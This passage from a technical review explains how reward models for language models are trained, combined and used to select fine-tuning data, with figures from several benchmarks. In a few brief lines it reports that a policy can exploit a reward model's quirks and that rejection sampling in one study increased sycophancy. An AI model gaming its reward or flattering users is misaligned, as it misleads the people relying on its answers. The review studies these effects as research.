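That second possibility makes it difficult to decide how close the two responses in a pair should be. Close pairs are often the most informative, but a verifier is also more likely to mislabel them. Zeng and colleagues avoided mislabelled pairs by requiring a wide gap between the responses, while Li and colleagues included pairs with narrow gaps. A reward model trained on wide gaps may be unable to judge close pairs. Paul and colleagues found that most reward models struggled to distinguish degrees of partial correctness in code, although this part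 of their benchmark had only 37 pairs.

### Clues that reveal the label

A pair can also be too easy because something unrelated to quality reveals which response was chosen. *RM-R1* reports this problem in one subset of Skywork's widely reused collection of about 80,000 pairs. The subset made up about 30 percent of the collection and covered mostly mathematics and code. Every rejected response in it contained a stray formatting marker that normally opens a turn in a chat, and no chosen response did. The rejected responses also tended to contain several turns of conversation, while the chosen ones tended to contain only one. A reward model could therefore label the whole subset correctly without checking any calculation or program. *RM-R1* excluded the subset from training.

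Balancing the data can remove less obvious clues. If most of the right answers came from one model and most of the wrong ones from another, a reward model could score well by recognizing which model wrote each answer. Zhou and colleagues prevented this in Libra by taking equal numbers of right and wrong answers from each model.

Developers can also test whether misleading clues sway a finished reward model. Paul and colleagues used pairs of correct and incorrect programs modified with tricks meant to fool a judge. Their 8-billion-parameter model chose correctly for 72 to 75 percent of these pairs, depending on the programming language, compared with 91.8 percent of ordinary correctness pairs. The two tests use different programs, so the tricks may not account for the whole difference. The 7-billion-parameter reward model that Zeng and colleagues trained on pass rates scored 62 to 63 percent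 on the modified pairs.

### Correct but unreadable

Programs A and B both pass every test, so the rule never compares them, even if one has clear variable names and the other is hard to follow. Pass rates don't measure readability, and they are weak evidence of speed or security unless someone writes tests for them. Paul and colleagues measured the effect on a benchmark of about 8,900 code pairs, where guessing would score 50 percent.

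| Reward model | Training pairs | Correctness | Speed | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceCodeRM-7B | Test pass rates | 82.5% | 55.5% | 59.4% | 57.6% |
| AceCodeRM-32B | Test pass rates | 73.7% | 57.9% | 46.4% | 49.6% |
| Themis-RM-8B variant | Correctness only | 90.3% | 58.8% | 62.3% | 75.6% |
| Themis-RM-8B variant | Readability only | 76.6% | 60.2% | 71.1% | 67.7% |
| Themis-RM-8B | All criteria | 91.8% | 83.7% | 86.1% | 93.3% |

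The two AceCodeRM models, which Zeng and colleagues trained with the rule from the worked example, performed close to chance on readability. The Themis variant trained only on correctness did slightly better, perhaps because its pairs included real bug fixes, and programmers often tidy up code while fixing it.

A lack of readability pairs doesn't fully explain the low readability scores. The variant trained only on readability pairs scored 71.1 percent on readability, while the model trained on all criteria scored 86.1 percent. That model also had more training pairs, so its higher score could come from variety, quantity or both. Training on the other criteria didn't reduce its accuracy on correctness. Most of the benchmark's readability pairs come from changes that project maintainers accepted on GitHub, so the readability scores largely measure agreement with those programmers' habits.

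## Should one reward model cover every capability?

Paul and colleagues' code reward model judged readability better when its training data also covered correctness, speed and security. But mixing data doesn't always help. Wang and colleagues got better results from parts of Nvidia's HelpSteer3-Preference than from the whole dataset. A developer with comparisons for chat, code and mathematics therefore has to decide whether to train one reward model on everything or several that work together.

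### How each design ranks answers

For Llama 3, Meta trained one reward model on comparisons from all its capabilities. The reward model gives each answer a single score, and the answer with the highest score is chosen. Training one model costs less than training several, and nobody has to decide which capability a prompt belongs to. That can be difficult, since a request to fix a program and explain the bug in Portuguese involves at least two. The reward model can also apply what it learns about one subject to another. The drawback is that it has to combine standards into a single score even when they conflict.

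For Llama 2, Meta had trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, because the most helpful answer can be unsafe. Both gave scores between 0 and 1, which Meta combined with a rule:

```
combined score = safety score        if the prompt was tagged as risky,
                                     or the safety score is below 0.15
               = helpfulness score   otherwise
```

Suppose a user asks how to get rid of a wasps' nest, and Meta's helpfulness and safety reward models score two answers. Answer A suggests petrol and scores 0.85 for helpfulness and 0.10 for safety. Answer B suggests a commercial spray and scores 0.75 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety. If Meta hasn't tagged the prompt as risky, B ranks higher, because A's safety score is low enough to become its final score, while B keeps its helpfulness score. Neither model was trained only on data for its own capability.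 About a tenth of the safety model's training data concerned helpfulness, which made it better at comparing two safe answers.

A developer can also take a weighted average of the scores. With equal weights, A gets 0.48 and B gets 0.85. With 90 percent of the weight on helpfulness, A scores higher, 0.775 to 0.770, because a weighted average lets helpfulness make up for danger. Averaging is also unreliable when the scores have different ranges. If one reward model's scores run from −20 to 20 and another's from −2 to 2, the first largely determines the average. When comparing reward models, Malik and colleagues avoided this problem by converting scores to ranks.

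A gate, or router, reads the prompt and either sets the weights or picks one reward model to do the scoring. Merging instead averages the parameters of several networks with the same architecture:

```
merged parameters = (1 - λ) · general reward model + λ · specialist
```

The result is a single network that costs no more to run than one reward model.

A generative reward model writes an assessment before it gives a verdict, so it can apply different criteria to a poem and a program. Wang and colleagues' model rates each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5. For a pair, it also gives a ranking from 1 (the first answer is much better) to 6 (the second is much better). Ratings can order any number of answers, but Malik and colleagues found that language models used as judges tended to give several answers the same rating, even on a ten-point scale. Direct comparisons avoid most ties, but comparing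 every pair among 30 answers takes 435 judgements.

### What happened when Nvidia mixed its data

Wang and colleagues trained scalar reward models, which output one number, on nine combinations of Nvidia's four subsets. They trained generative models on three of those combinations.

| Training data | Comparisons in the subsets | Scalar: RM-Bench | Scalar: JudgeBench | Generative: RM-Bench | Generative: JudgeBench |
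|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four subsets | 40,476 | 78.5% | 68.9% | 82.7% | 75.1% |
| General, science and code | 32,413 | 79.9% | 73.7% | 82.8% | 73.4% |
| Multilingual only | 8,063 | 82.4% | 69.4% | 84.2% | 72.3% |

The scalar model trained on everything scored 3.9 points below the best model on RM-Bench and 4.8 points below the best on JudgeBench, but no single model had both of those top scores. The JudgeBench gap is only 17 of 350 pairs. Wang and colleagues tried three learning rates, evaluated several checkpoints and reported one result per combination, so differences of a point or two mean little.

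They attribute the loss from mixing to different style preferences in the data. A model trained on all of it learns a compromise about how much length matters. When both answers were concise, the English model (trained on general, science and code comparisons) picked the correct one 84.6 percent of the time and the multilingual model 84.7 percent. When the wrong answer was longer, the English model's accuracy fell to 59.8 percent and the multilingual model's only to 78.3 percent. In the multilingual data, chosen answers were on average 3.6 percent longer than rejected ones, the smallest difference of any subset.

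That conflict concerns standards of quality more than subject matter. The multilingual model had no English comparisons, yet it scored 86.2 percent on RM-Bench's chat section, compared with 73.6 percent for the model trained on everything. Splitting the data by subject would not have fixed this. The model trained on everything actually beat each single-subset model in the section closest to that model's subject:

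| RM-Bench section | Closest single subset | Single subset | All four subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | General | 71.9% | 73.6% |
| Mathematics | Science | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| Code | Code | 65.5% | 66.1% |

The margins are small, and the mixed model had two to eight times as much data. Still, these results don't support training a separate reward model on each of Nvidia's subsets.

Mixing the data hurt generative models less. Training on all of it gave an RM-Bench score 1.5 points lower than training on multilingual data alone, but the best JudgeBench score of the three. Averaging 32 assessments per judgement raised all the scores but did not change the pattern. Wang and colleagues conclude that generative models adapt better to differences between subsets. This is plausible, since such a model can give weight to comments in one program and disregard them in another.

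However, the generative models also started from a different language model, one with 49 billion parameters that Nvidia had already trained to reason. When Wang and colleagues started from the 70-billion-parameter model they had used for the scalar versions, the generative model scored only 72.5 percent on RM-Bench and 53.4 percent on JudgeBench. Writing an assessment is therefore not enough by itself to produce high scores. The generative model also took far more computation to train, 3,264 node-hours on all four subsets compared with 30 for the scalar model, and a single generative judgement can take more than 100 times as much computation as a scalar one.

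### What an average hides

Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 to show where a reward model is weak. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains, and about 70 percent of them are previously unreleased requests from real users. In five domains, the reward model must score the one correct answer above three incorrect ones, so random guessing is right 25 percent of the time.

- **Factuality** (475 prompts) tests whether the reward model notices false statements. Two language models had to agree on which answers were accurate.
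- **Precise instruction following** (160) adds a constraint, such as answering without the letter "u", which a program checks. All four answers come from the same model, so that they are similar in other respects.
- **Mathematics** (183) ranges from school geometry to university calculus. The researchers checked every item by hand.
- **Safety** (450) tests whether the reward model favours refusing or complying in the right cases.
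- **Focus** (495) pairs a relevant answer with answers to slightly altered versions of the question.
- **Ties** (102) uses the questions with several correct answers.

The overall score is the plain average of the six domains, so the 102 prompts about ties count as much as the 495 about focus. These were some of the leading models when the benchmark appeared in 2025:

| Domain | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | Gemini 2.5 Pro | QRM-Gemma-2-27B |
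|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 87.2 | 75.5 | 78.5 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 54.4 | 61.9 | 37.2 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 | 72.7 | 89.8 | 70.0 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 91.3 | 88.1 | 95.8 |
| Focus | 98.4 | 96.8 | 80.5 | 95.4 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 90.1 | 81.1 | 83.2 |
| Average | 84.1 | 82.1 | 79.5 | 76.7 |

The top-ranked reward model averaged 84.1 but failed about a third of the items on precise instructions. QRM-Gemma-2-27B had a respectable average but scored not far above chance on those items. A developer could not see this weakness from the average, and would get poor guidance if they used it to train a model on word limits and formatting rules.

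The table also suggests how much a developer could gain by using a different reward model for each domain. The best scores in each domain among the 21 top models that Malik and colleagues list average 88.2, about 4 points above the leader's average. This assumes that the developer knows every prompt's domain and which model is best at it. The score for precise instructions would stay at 66.3, because no other listed model beats the leader there. A program that directly checks whether a response follows such instructions is more useful than another reward model.

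Malik and colleagues also trained reward models on two collections of preference pairs, about 270,000 from the Tulu project and about 80,000 from Skywork. Starting from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model trained on Tulu's data scored 75.4 on factuality and 76.2 on focus, while the one trained on Skywork's scored 62.5 and 92.3. Training on both gave 74.3 and 90.7, close to the better score in each domain, and raised the overall average to 72.8, from 69.4 with Tulu's data alone and 70.5 with Skywork's. In mathematics, however, the model trained on both scored 61.7, lower than with either collection alone.

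The underlying language model matters too. A reward model based on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 scored 71.6 on mathematics with the combined data, while one based on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 69.9. If a reward model is weak in one domain, switching to a different language model may help more than collecting more comparisons.

### Picking a reward model for each prompt

A router has to choose a reward model without knowing which answer is right. Wu and Lu (2025), in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, trained a router to choose among four small reward models. They first ran all four on about 50,000 labelled pairs and recorded which ones picked the right answer. They then trained a small language model to turn each prompt and its two answers into a vector, and trained the router to learn a vector for each reward model. The inner product of the pair's vector and a reward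 model's vector predicts how reliable that reward model will be on the pair, and the router picks the reward model with the highest value.

| Method | HelpSteer3 test pairs | RewardBench 2 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 81.4% | 87.7% |
| Majority vote of all four | 83.2% | 85.6% |
| Router | 90.3% | 87.9% |

Wu and Lu left out pairs that all four reward models got wrong, so a perfect router would score 100 percent. The router did well on pairs similar to its training data, but its advantage almost vanished on RewardBench 2. In four of the five domains they tested there, one of the reward models beat the router. In mathematics, for example, the best reward model scored 90.1 percent and the router 86.8 percent. Sending every mathematics prompt to that model would have worked better than using the router, though a developer would have to know in advance which model to choose.

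Wu and Lu then let the router keep learning while it labelled pairs for DPO. The resulting policy beat those trained with any single reward model on all five benchmarks, by 0.4 to 2.5 points. But the router's feedback during this stage is questionable, because it counts its choice of reward model as successful when the policy's DPO loss on the new label is low. That happens when the policy already favours the answer labelled as chosen, so the router could learn to pick reward models that agree with the policy rather than accurate ones. In a test with known labels, this stage raised the router's accuracy only from 87.9 to 88.2 percent.

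*RLAR* (2026) found that having a language model pick a reward model for each case, based on the prompt, the answers and descriptions of the reward models, worked better than averaging the scores of leading reward models. Averaging did little to improve on the best single model, and including 50 models in the average made the results considerably worse.

### Merging specialists

Merging can add knowledge of a subject without any new comparisons. *DogeRM* (2024) merged a general reward model with a language model trained for mathematics but not trained to score answers. It reports a 30 percent improvement on RewardBench's mathematics section but only 3 percent on another benchmark, Auto-J Eval. The larger figure may be unreliable because of the formatting clues in RewardBench's mathematics answers. The balance λ also has to suit the models, and *DogeRM* tested values from 0 to 1 in steps of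 0.05.

*UMM-RM* (2025) uses merging for a different purpose, to give a policy fewer quirks to exploit. It splits parts of a reward model into several expert networks, trains them, and averages them back into an ordinary network. The averaging is meant to dilute the quirks of any one expert.

A developer can also keep the rewards separate and merge the policies. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a company's language model trained with separate rewards for instruction following, function calling (using external tools) and general quality. Training one policy on the rewards for instruction following and function calling together raised its instruction-following score from 0.731 to 0.801 but lowered its function-calling score from 61.2 to 54.5. Adding the general reward restored function calling but pushed instruction following down to 0.687, below its starting score.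 The developers therefore trained one policy per reward and merged the three. Separate reward models, even accurate ones, don't remove the difficulty of satisfying them all with a single policy.

### Specialists against a mixture of equal size

The best recent case for a specialist reward model is *CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). They trained a reward model on programs that a policy wrote during its own reinforcement learning. In each pair, the chosen program passed every test and the rejected program failed at least one. They then used the reward model to train Qwen3-8B-Base to write code, and compared the results with those from other sources of reward on four coding benchmarks.

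| Source of reward | Average score after training |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 25.0 |
| General reward model (Skywork) | 29.3 |
| General reward model with added code checks | 32.0 |
| AceCodeRM-7B | 33.2 |
| Running the tests | 37.0 |
| CodeScaler | 38.6 |

The added checks discard programs with invalid syntax and give them the lowest reward. CodeScaler used them too, so the fairest comparison is its 38.6 against the general model's 32.0. But the two reward models also learned from different data, and CodeScaler's came from a policy much like the one it later trained. Specializing in code is not enough without good pairs. AceCodeRM-7B, the code specialist trained by Zeng and colleagues, had a much smaller advantage, and it was slightly worse than the general model at picking the best of eight finished programs, averaging 40.5 against 41.2, while CodeScaler reached 44.2.

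CodeScaler also beat the general model outside code. On RM-Bench, it scored 83.0 percent on chat and 79.9 percent on mathematics, compared with the general model's 80.6 and 75.0 percent. Zhu and colleagues conclude that learning to judge code improves judgement in general. CodeScaler's 96.4 percent on safety is harder to attribute to code pairs and is probably due in large part to the model that training started from.

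Experiments with images suggest that reward models do better when trained on mixed data. *Visual-ERM* (2026) trained reward models to check code that reproduces charts, tables and vector graphics. Training on all three gave the best overall results, while a model trained only on tables scored 53.6 on tables and 17.1 on charts. *Omni-Reward* (2025) also found that models trained on data from several media generalized much better than models trained on data from one.

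None of these experiments shows that specialists beat a mixture of equal size, because the amount of data, its source or the starting model also differs. Malik and colleagues found that training on only part of either the Tulu or the Skywork collection made their reward models worse, so size alone matters. One of Nvidia's tests comes close to matching size, with 18,638 comparisons in the general subset and 21,838 in the other three combined. Scalar models trained on the general subset and on the mixture of the other three scored 77.1 and 77.2 percent respectively on RM-Bench, and 69.7 and 70.3 percent on JudgeBench. The mixture model scored higher on chat (74.0 versus 71.9 percent), even though its data left out the general prompts, but lower on mathematics (74.1 versus 79.8 percent).

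A proper test would train two reward models from the same language model, one on 8,000 code comparisons and the other on 2,000 comparisons from each of four subjects, and compare their accuracy on code. Until someone runs that test, a single mixed model is the sensible default, as long as the developer checks its accuracy in each domain. A specialist model is worth adding where that check finds a weakness and reliable pairs are available. Safety is a separate case because a developer may want a dangerous answer to rank below a safe one, however helpful it is. A rule like Llama 2's can enforce that ranking when the safety model detects the danger.

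## How does a reward model select training samples?

A reward model changes the policy only if the developer uses its scores. One way to use them is rejection sampling, which Meta used for Llama 3. Lambert describes the method as very widely used but poorly documented, with no standard implementation.

### The algorithm

```
for each round:
    for each prompt x:
        sample N responses from the current policy
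        score each response with the reward model
        keep the response y* with the highest score
    fine-tune on the pairs (x, y*) with the ordinary SFT loss
    use the fine-tuned model as the policy in the next round
```

The N responses have to differ, so developers set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, well above zero. The prompts often come from an earlier stage of fine-tuning, though Lambert warns that reusing all of them can cause some overfitting.

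*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (Patel, 2025) presents the method as a way to train a model despite the shortage of good answers to imitate, because the policy generates its own training examples.

Fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in a kept response, so the policy also learns any mistakes in that response. Discarded responses don't enter the loss, whereas DPO also trains the policy away from the rejected response.

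The term "rejection sampling" comes from statistics, where it means accepting or rejecting each sample at random. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) gives a version for rewards that accepts a response with probability exp((r − r_max)/α), where r is the response's score, r_max is the highest possible score, and α sets how strict the selection is. With α at 0.5, a response that scores 2 points below the maximum has a 1.8 percent chance of acceptance. At the strict settings developers want, this rule would reject almost every response, so they keep a fixed share instead, such as one in N.

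### From Llama 3 to current models

For Llama 3, Meta sampled 10 to 30 responses per prompt, usually from the best checkpoint of the previous round but sometimes from the checkpoint that was best at the capability in question. In later rounds, Meta added system prompts (instructions placed before the user's request) to get a tone, style or format that suited each capability. For code, Meta asked for readable, well-documented programs. In one example, a function counts the ways to climb a staircase. The version written with a system prompt has comments and clearer variable names, and it stores two numbers instead of a whole array.

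Meta adapted the procedure to other capabilities. For multilingual prompts, it checked that each response was in the right language and script before the reward model scored it. In the last round, it used a temperature of 0.6 because higher values sometimes made the model switch languages mid-answer. Meta didn't use rejection sampling for tool use, where it saw no gain on its benchmarks.

Developers have since come to use verifiers for much of the selection. *GLM-4.5* (2025), a report from the Chinese developer Z.ai, describes collecting millions of samples from expert models for reasoning, agentic tasks and chat. Z.ai first removed samples that were repetitive, truncated, too short or badly formatted. It then checked the answers to objective questions and confirmed that tool calls followed the protocol and reached the expected end state. It used reward models only for subjective questions.

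Several recent recipes also sample from a policy already trained with reinforcement learning. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which presents a model for robots and other physical agents, describes sampling four solutions per question from such a policy and keeping about a million after filtering. The developers then trained a fresh copy of the pretrained model on these solutions and used it to start a second stage of reinforcement learning. For *MintAct* (2026), an agent that operates phones, computers and websites, the developers used reinforcement learning to train one specialist per domain. An AI judge selected the specialists' successful attempts, and the developers fine-tuned a single model on an equal share from each domain.

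The samples can also come from another developer's model. *Marathoner* (2026) had Kimi K3 attempt tens of thousands of software tasks, then trained a 9-billion-parameter model on the 40,820 attempts that passed every unit test. *RubricHub* (2026) pools responses from several models and scores them against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for each prompt. It discards responses below a threshold and keeps the best of the rest. *Helios* (2025), on a language model for the energy industry, still follows the older method. It describes training a reward model on pairs, ranking candidate answers with it and fine-tuning on the top few.

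*WHALE* (2026) describes an online variant that samples a small batch, keeps the responses that a verifier accepts, updates the policy and samples again. This is close to reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, because in both methods the policy keeps learning from its newest attempts.

DeepSeek has moved further from the Llama 3 recipe. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it no longer uses reward models that output a single number. For tasks that are hard to verify, the policy itself acts as a generative reward model, guided by rubrics, and its judgements serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek then combines more than ten specialist models without selecting samples. The final model writes its own responses and learns to match the relevant specialist's probabilities at every token.

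### Does selection help?

*daVinci-Agency* (2026) tests selection while holding the amount of data constant. The researchers fine-tuned GLM-4.6 on 1,181 of its own attempts at long tasks. Unfiltered attempts made the model much worse, with an average benchmark score of 0.205. The same number of filtered attempts gave an average of 0.421, slightly above the original model's score.

Rejection sampling before DPO seems to help more when the policy has more left to learn. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) compares DPO alone with rejection sampling followed by DPO. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 31.0 percent before either stage, 37.1 with DPO alone and 42.8 with both. The number of preference pairs differed by only 7 percent, so it doesn't explain the gap. A 27-billion-parameter model scored 79.0 percent at the start, 78.8 with DPO alone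 and 79.6 with both.

Fine-tuning on selected samples can also fail to improve a model. In *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026), a small model tried eight times per prompt to rank the right item first. It succeeded at least once on 1,940 of 6,000 prompts, but fine-tuning on those successes never improved on the starting model in development tests. One likely reason is that the selected samples came from prompts the model could already handle.

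These experiments don't show whether a learned reward model chooses well. *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) provides more direct evidence. The model's developers sampled responses from a policy trained by reinforcement learning, used a reward model to pick the best ones and fine-tuned on them, which raised an average benchmark score from 75.32 to 76.33. But some of that gain may come from the stronger policy that generated the samples. Lambert suggests training a second model on randomly chosen responses from the same pool as a control. If the model trained on high-scoring responses does no better, either the reward model isn't helping or the samples are too alike for the choice to matter.

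### Best per prompt or best overall?

A developer with a table of scores can keep the highest-scoring response to each prompt or the highest-scoring responses overall. Suppose a policy gives four responses to each of two chat prompts and two coding prompts, and the developer wants to keep four of the 16 responses.

| Prompt | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
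| Chat: why is the sky blue? | 2.1 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chat: write a birthday toast | 3.6 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Code: find the second-largest number | −0.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 | −1.1 |
| Code: repair a database query | 0.4 | −0.8 | 0.9 | 1.6 |

Keeping the highest-scoring response to each prompt selects those with scores of 3.4, 3.6, 1.2 and 1.6. Keeping the four highest-scoring responses overall selects those with scores of 3.6, 3.4, 3.1 and 3.0. These are all chat responses, so a policy fine-tuned on them would get no code examples.

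The low coding scores may not mean that the programs are bad, because adding the same constant to all of a prompt's scores makes no difference in training on pairs. If all eight coding scores were 3 points higher, the four highest-scoring responses overall would be three programs and one toast, but the highest-scoring response to each prompt would stay the same.

Keeping the highest-scoring responses overall has the advantage that it can drop a prompt whose responses are all poor, whereas keeping the best response to each prompt cannot. This works only to the extent that scores are comparable across prompts, as they partly were in Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's experiments. RubricHub uses a threshold for the same purpose, and rubric scores suit it better because they run from 0 to 1 for every prompt. To drop weak prompts without losing a whole capability, a developer can set a quota for each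 capability and fill it with that capability's highest-scoring responses.

Some developers keep more than one response per prompt but set a limit, so that easy prompts don't dominate when a verifier accepts every correct response. If a policy makes eight attempts at each problem, it produces an average of 7.2 correct solutions to a problem it solves 90 percent of the time and 0.8 to one it solves 10 percent of the time, a ratio of nine to one. A limit of two solutions per problem reduces the ratio to less than three to one. *ActICL* (2026) and *Zephyrus-R1* (2026) both describe a limit of two. *Zephyrus-R1*, which concerns an agent for weather questions, breaks ties among correct attempts in favor of fewer execution errors, then fewer turns, then shorter responses.

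### What more samples buy

Taking more samples raises the best score, but by less and less. Suppose the scores of a policy's responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution, and measure them in standard deviations from their mean. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives an exact formula for ranked samples, which for the highest of N becomes:

```
expected best of N = N · ∫ x · Φ(x)^(N-1) · φ(x) dx
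```

Here φ(x) is the density of the bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the probability that a sample falls below x. Any of the N samples can be the best, and the other N − 1 must then fall below it. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives an approximation that needs no integration: (0.2069 · ln(ln N) + 0.942)⁴. This is 1.54 for 10 samples and 2.04 for 30.

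The developer cares about quality, which the score only partly reflects. If score and quality are jointly normal with correlation ρ, a response with a score s standard deviations above the mean has an expected quality ρ · s standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.5, choosing the highest-scoring of 10 responses raises expected quality by 0.77 standard deviations, and choosing the highest-scoring of 30 raises it by 1.02.

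| Responses per prompt | Best score (standard deviations above the mean) | Gain in quality at correlation 0.5 | Maximum win rate | Bound on divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 67% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 | 80% | 0.64 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 91% | 1.40 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 1.02 | 97% | 2.43 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 99% | 3.62 |

Going from 10 samples to 30 triples the compute used for sampling and improves the selected response by a quarter of a standard deviation in quality. A better reward model can improve it more. Under the same assumptions, a reward model with a correlation of 0.5 picks the better of two random responses two-thirds of the time, and one with a correlation of 0.75 does so 77 percent of the time. The response that the second model selects from 10 samples is, on average, 1.15 standard deviations better than a random response. The first model would need about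 60 samples to match that.

The correlation has to hold among responses to the same prompt. A reward model that only scores responses to easy prompts higher can have a high correlation across a whole dataset without helping to choose between two responses to the same prompt.

The assumption that scores are normally distributed is only roughly right. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) plotted the scores of 400 responses to each of two prompts under two reward models and approximated them with normal curves, but they note that scores are often skewed or clustered. The assumption that the correlation stays the same at very high scores is more doubtful, because selecting too strongly can lead to over-optimisation.

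Repeating selection and fine-tuning over several rounds can achieve the same quality with fewer samples than a single round. If fine-tuning reproduced the selected responses perfectly, each response from the new policy would be as good as the best of 10 from the old one. The best of 10 new responses would then be as good as the best of 100 old ones, using 20 samples per prompt instead of 100. Real fine-tuning imitates less perfectly, and Meta also retrained its reward model between rounds, so this calculation only suggests why developers repeat the procedure.

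### How far selection moves the policy

Developers also measure how much selection changes the policy, because a policy that stays close to the original is more likely to keep its other abilities. They usually use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate it, they divide each selected response's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one, take the logarithm, and average the results. A divergence of 0 means that the policy has not changed.

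For best-of-N, the calculation is short. Let u be the share of the original policy's responses that score below a given response. A single random response is equally likely to have any value of u between 0 and 1, while the best of N tends to have a high one:

```
density of u for one random response:   1
density of u for the best of N:         N · u^(N-1)

divergence = average of log(N · u^(N-1)) over best-of-N responses
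           = log N + (N-1) · (average of log u)
           = log N - (N-1)/N        since the average of log u is -1/N
```

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one of which scores higher. At most, the new policy gives the better answer every time, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, for any N. The formula gives 3.62 for N = 100 and keeps growing as N increases. The bound is close to the true value when N is small enough that the policy is unlikely to write the same response twice. This is usually the case for long answers, but not when the policy answers with a bare yes or no.

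Beirami and colleagues also proved that the best of N samples beats a separate response from the original policy at most N/(N+1) of the time. If there are no ties, each of the N + 1 responses is equally likely to have the highest score, so the separate response wins with probability 1/(N+1). A win here means a higher score from the reward model, and people might not prefer the same response.

Selection is also a limited way to teach a policy something new, because best-of-N can make a response at most N times as likely as before. If a policy solves a problem one time in ten, 10 samples will include a correct solution 65 percent of the time, and 30 samples will include one 96 percent of the time. If it solves the problem one time in a thousand, 30 samples will include a correct solution only 3 percent of the time.

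The divergence measures the size of a change but not its direction. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that rejection sampling with an outside reward model reduced some kinds of bad behaviour but increased sycophancy. A developer therefore also has to test the policy's behaviour.

### Filtering data that already exists

A developer can also use a reward model to clean up a finished dataset. Meta did this with the training examples for Llama 3, most of which were model-generated. Meta counted an example as high quality if its reward score was in the top quarter or if a Llama model gave it the maximum score. The Llama model rated general English on a three-point scale and code on a two-point scale.

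The reward model and the Llama judge often selected different examples. Meta kept any example that either one selected, which found the most good examples in an internal test. Requiring both to select an example lets fewer bad examples through but loses more good ones. If the reward model selects 25 percent of examples and the judge independently selects 40 percent, accepting either selection keeps 55 percent of the data, while requiring both keeps 10 percent.

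Strict filters can also remove the hardest prompts. Meta found bugs in its rejection-sampled code, and it couldn't run much of that code because users had asked for fragments or pseudocode. So it had earlier versions of Llama 3 judge each example on correctness and style, and kept only the examples that passed both. Benchmark scores fell at first because the filter removed a disproportionate share of the difficult prompts. Meta recovered the loss by revising the responses to some of the hardest prompts until they passed.

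After scoring conversations for quality and difficulty, Meta grouped similar ones and sorted each group by the product of the two scores. It then went down each group, keeping a conversation only if it wasn't too similar to those already kept. Without a step like this, the top quarter could contain many near-copies of the same good answer.

Developers can also reuse other rewards as filters. For *GLM-5* (2026), Z.ai used reinforcement learning to train an expert model to make presentation slides, then used the same reward functions to choose slides for fine-tuning. One requirement was that the code for each page be valid and compile.

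### Whole solutions and single steps

Reasoning data needs its steps checked as well as its final answers, because a solution can reach the right answer through a wrong step. An outcome reward model gives one score to a whole solution, while a process reward model scores each step given the problem and the steps before it. Meta trained both kinds for Llama 3 and used them to remove solutions with faulty intermediate steps. For harder prompts, it combined process reward models with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many continuations and spends more effort on promising ones.

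To filter whole solutions, a developer has to turn the step scores into a single number. Suppose a four-step solution has scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.20 and 0.90. The minimum (0.20) and the product (0.15) show that there is a bad step, while the average (0.74) hides it. The product also penalizes longer solutions, since ten steps that each score 0.95 have a product of only 0.60.

Selection also depends on what a step score measures. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes scores for whether a step is correct from scores for how much it contributes to reaching the right answer. For example, crossing out the sixes in 16/64 is invalid but gives the right answer, 1/4. A model trained on correctness should give that step a low score, while one trained to predict success may give it a high score. Filtering out bad reasoning therefore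 requires correctness scores.

Step-level checks can also save good work from a failed attempt. *WEFT* (2026) divides a long task into smaller parts, each with its own verifier. When a part fails, the developers restore the state from just before it and resample only that part. If a task has five parts and a model completes each with probability 0.7, it completes all five in one go only 17 percent of the time. With up to two more tries at each part, it does so 87 percent of the time. The finished example contains only the successful tries, so it gives a policy trained on it no examples of recovering from a mistake.

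*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) combines a reward model with a verifier to select training data for software agents. The agent proposes several actions at each step, and a generative reward model uses a rubric to pick one. The attempt enters the training data only if the final result passes its tests.

### Preference pairs from ranked samples

Rejection sampling uses only the top-ranked responses. Developers can also use low-scoring ones by pairing each with a high-scoring response and training on the pair with DPO. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) sampled eight responses per input, paired the best with the worst, and kept the pair only if their scores differed by more than 0.2.

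Pairing the best response with the worst works with a few samples but not with many. Xiao and colleagues sampled between 5 and 200 responses per prompt and trained four models on the resulting pairs. Sampling more responses did not steadily improve the models and often made them worse. To find out why, they took 200 responses per prompt and picked seven: the best, the worst, the one nearest the mean, and those nearest to one and two standard deviations on either side. For each of the four models, they trained a policy on each of the 21 possible kinds of pair, 84 policies in all, and tested them on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares answers.

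| Chosen response | Rejected response | Result for Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | Lowest score | About 45% |
| 2 standard deviations above the mean | 2 below | 48.2% |
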